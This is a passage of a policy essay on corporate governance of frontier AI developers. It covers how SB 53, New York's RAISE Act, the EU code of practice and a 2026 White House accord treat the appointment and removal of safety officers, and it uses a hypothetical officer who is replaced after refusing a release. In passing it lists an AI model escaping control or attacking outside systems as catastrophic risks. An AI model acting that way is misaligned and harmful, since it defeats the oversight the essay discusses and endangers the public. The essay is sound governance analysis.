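SB 53 may also not cover a promise made in a company's best-known safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the Responsible Scaling Policy mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer, breaking a promise about that post might not violate SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

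SB 53 requires large developers to publish, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They don't have to disclose that their safety officer opposed the release, or that someone else held the post a week earlier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but did not specify who would choose them or who could remove them. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53, and it is unclear whether the amended act keeps that requirement. Neither the amended act nor Illinois' SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, appears to include a rule on removal.

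### The EU code's five levels of responsibility

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply, though Meta refused to sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

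Signatories must allocate responsibility for systemic risk at several levels. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts five. The first is the "management body in its supervisory function" (normally the board of directors in a US company) or another independent body. The others are executives, operational teams, internal auditors and outside auditors. OpenAI, for instance, gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary an oversight role for EU purposes.

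A company can also presume that it has allocated responsibility properly if it adopts an arrangement described in Commitment 8 of the code. Under this arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work and must not run the activities that create the risk.

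Because of this separation, neither Jared Kaplan, who is both chief science officer and RSO, nor the OpenAI vice president in charge of research and safety would fit the monitoring role in the model arrangement. But Anthropic and OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, and a signatory can choose a different arrangement if it suits the company's structure.

Under the code, signatories should also give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, and should not retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The code doesn't specify who appoints the monitoring executive. A chief executive could choose a chief risk officer with no research duties, replace that person after a dispute, and still keep the roles separate as the code describes.

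*The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that the code's signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. If an official noticed that a new person was responsible for the assessment, the official could ask why, though the code does not expressly require the company to report the change.

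### The White House Accord's board committee

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

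The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page accord, which has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, and to make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

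This is probably the accord's most useful promise for a safety officer, because it could give the officer a routine channel to the directors, like the one risk officers at large US banks have.

The accord does not give the committee a say over who leads the internal team. It tells companies to "empower" the team, which arguably rules out dismissing its leader for finding a problem, but it sets no procedure for removal. It also does not define "independent". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. A company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor. If xAI has no board, it would have to create an equivalent.

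### Why a refusal is weaker than a report

Whistleblower protection forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of problems to certain people. The employee normally has to bring a claim after losing the job or title. Dismissal protection applies before the officer is removed and does not depend on a report. If a chief executive needs the board's consent to remove a safety officer, that requirement applies whether or not the officer has accused the executive of breaking the law.

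Suppose Lena Ortiz is head of model safety at a large developer in San Francisco, and the company's framework requires her approval for every release. On Monday she refuses to approve a model, writing only that the tests have not persuaded her. On Wednesday the chief executive gives her title to a colleague and moves her to a research job at the same salary. The colleague approves the model on Thursday.

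The company has probably followed its framework, because the head of model safety approved the release. SB 53's whistleblower rules probably don't help Ortiz either. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which clearly includes her. But she must also have disclosed information that gave her reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Finding some tests unconvincing doesn't meet either condition.

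A safety officer who refuses to help release a model might also have an argument under California's general whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee for refusing to take part in an unlawful act. If the developer's safety framework required a particular safeguard that the model lacked, releasing the model would violate SB 53, and her refusal could be protected. The argument is much harder to make if the framework lets management decide whether safeguards are adequate, as OpenAI's does.

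Ortiz would have been in a stronger position if her message on Monday had described the danger, for example by saying that the model gave testers expert-level help in making a pathogen that might kill hundreds of people. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over" the employee, so a message to the chief executive can qualify. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes its protection of internal reports.

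Ortiz could then sue. If she showed that her report contributed to the decision to replace her, the company would have to prove that it would have replaced her anyway. Her removal only two days after the report would help her case. She could also ask a court for an immediate order protecting her position, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

She might still lose. The company could argue that moving her at the same salary was an ordinary reassignment, and she would have to show that losing her title was serious enough to count as retaliation. Even if she won, a claim about her treatment at work would not by itself have suspended the release.

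An officer who expects a dispute should therefore describe the danger and the evidence for it in writing, rather than only refusing approval. This takes little effort, but it can turn a professional disagreement into a formal accusation, which some officers will want to avoid making against a chief executive they see every day.

#### What the law leaves out

Many serious risks don't meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a listed cause, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon or escaping control. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs is excluded, however large. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will keep quiet because they cannot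 calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough to qualify.

The company must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports. Employees may use it if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Anonymity is of little use to a safety officer. If the officer is the only person whose approval the company needs, everyone will know who objected.

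The board must receive quarterly updates on reports made through this channel, and the person who made a report must receive monthly updates. The quarterly updates could help directors see that several employees have the same concern. But a quarter is much longer than the three days between Ortiz's refusal and her successor's approval.

The penalties are also small. The institute notes that California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. Such a fine would matter little to a large developer, though an employee's lawsuit could cost it more.

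### Federal bills and Amodei's five principles

No federal proposal under discussion in late 2026 is known to include a rule on appointing or removing safety officers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June, the same week as a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn was a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. Three other bills that Amodei supports, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, mainly aim to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

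These bills could still affect safety officers by overriding state law. Anthropic's leaked draft would have replaced much of it, according to thezvi. If Congress overrode SB 53 without enacting an equivalent, a developer that broke its own published rule on removing officers might no longer face a fine, and officers might lose the whistleblower protection described above. Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

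Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a pace of development that safety work can match. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises all five, and none appears to concern a company's own safety officer.

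Some of these measures would still make replacing the officer less useful. If the government could block an unsafe model, a cooperative successor's approval would not be enough to release it. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, might notice if an officer who had raised objections stopped attending meetings. But thezvi says developers have so far given them less than full employee access, partly to protect intellectual property.

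Amodei also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. If a chief executive had replaced an officer who opposed that use, directors would have time to investigate. The wait would not delay an ordinary release to customers.

Anthropic had published a longer proposal in June, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic (2026)), which calls for outside evaluation and regular disclosure of risks. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic wants a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers.

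Inside a company, a chief executive who can choose any employee as safety officer can likewise pick the most lenient one. A public body could not sensibly assign an employee to the post, but independent directors could approve the chief executive's choice.

### Earlier proposals for risk officers and internal auditors

Researchers recommended independent risk functions before any AI developer had published a frontier safety policy. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher who also co-wrote the paper on ethics boards, wrote much of this work. His *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*, first published in 2022, adapts a model common in banking. The teams that build AI systems form the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, and they advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors form the third, and they report to the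 board on whether the other two are working.

Most of the safety officers in today's policies resemble the second line of the three-lines model, because they challenge an AI system's developers but belong to management. Only the auditors in that model are independent of management, so a company can adopt it in full and still let the chief executive dismiss the head of risk.

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. The 50 practices they asked about, most of which had broad support, included an internal audit team that was independent of senior management and reported to the board. They also included a chief risk officer, described only as a senior executive responsible for risk management, so the survey can't show whether the experts wanted the board to control the officer's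 removal. The survey also predates SB 53, the EU code and the disputes at OpenAI.

Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that senior management could capture the auditors and that auditing would slow the company down. An auditor could help a dismissed safety officer by checking the stated reason for the dismissal, provided that the chief executive could not dismiss the auditor too.

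### The case for requiring the board's consent

Under a consent rule, the chief executive has to explain a removal before it takes effect. In Ortiz's case, the directors would have heard about the dispute on Wednesday, while they could still prevent the release.

The rule could also make officers less likely to soften their warnings for fear of losing their post. US investment funds have followed a similar rule for more than twenty years, so it is at least practical.

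Requiring directors to consent to the officer's removal would do little if the chief executive alone chose the officer. The requirement would give the chief executive more reason to appoint someone who never objects, because an officer who did object would be hard to remove. The same directors should therefore approve appointments and renewals.

Requiring a board vote to remove a safety officer may offer only limited protection, because directors usually trust the chief executive they chose. The non-executives at HBOS, for example, would probably have approved Paul Moore's removal. But directors who vote for a removal can't later claim they didn't know about it, and the vote puts the officer's warning before the board even if the officer loses. It would also help to give the decision to a small committee that already receives the officer's reports. The companies that signed the White House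 Accord have promised to have a suitable committee.

Requiring consent to remove an officer also doesn't guarantee that a bad one keeps the job. The chief executive only has to persuade a majority, and evidence of missed deadlines or careless tests should be enough.

### The case for leaving removal to the chief executive

Supporters of the chief executive's control can argue that one person should answer for safety. If the chief executive could not choose the safety officer and a model causes serious harm, the chief executive and the board may blame each other. This is a real problem when a release needs the officer's approval, because an officer whom management can't remove could block a model indefinitely.

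The company can solve it by deciding whether to release the model separately from whether to keep Ortiz. The directors could overrule her on this release, record their reasons and leave her in the post. They would then be responsible for the release, and she could still object to the next one.

A chief executive may need to act quickly against a safety officer who is too lax, and one who discovers that the officer ignored signs of a model attacking outside systems should not have to wait two weeks for a board meeting. The consent rule could let the chief executive suspend the officer at once and name a temporary replacement. The replacement could delay a model or add safeguards, but could not approve a disputed release until the directors had voted. This limit would prevent the chief executive from getting a release approved by installing a more cooperative officer overnight.

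A chief executive may also judge a safety officer's work better than the directors can. Amodei, for example, has worked in AI for more than a decade, while the directors Anthropic's trust is known to have elected built their careers in other fields.

This argument is strongest when the stated reason for removal is poor technical judgement. But the chief executive has more to gain from the release than anyone else present, so expertise alone does not make his assessment reliable. The directors could ask an embedded evaluator or the outside auditor for a second opinion. They can also judge some things without technical knowledge, such as whether anyone had criticised the officer's work before the dispute began.

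The hardest objection to answer is that a chief executive who cannot remove a safety officer may stop consulting that officer. The executive could settle the important questions about a release privately with trusted colleagues, then send the officer a finished file the night before the launch. Staff would notice whom the executive listened to and take their doubts to someone other than the officer. An officer chosen by the executive might have less job security but more influence, because the executive would want to hear their opinion.

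A company can give the officer a right to see test results, attend launch meetings and speak to the directors alone. These rights make exclusion easier to detect, but they can't make a chief executive confide in someone he distrusts. This matters less if a release needs the officer's approval, because the chief executive eventually has to provide the evidence, and the officer can withhold approval until they have had time to read it. An adviser can't hold up a release this way. OpenAI's chief executive can already decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so a rule that only secured its members' seats might still leave them out of the decision.
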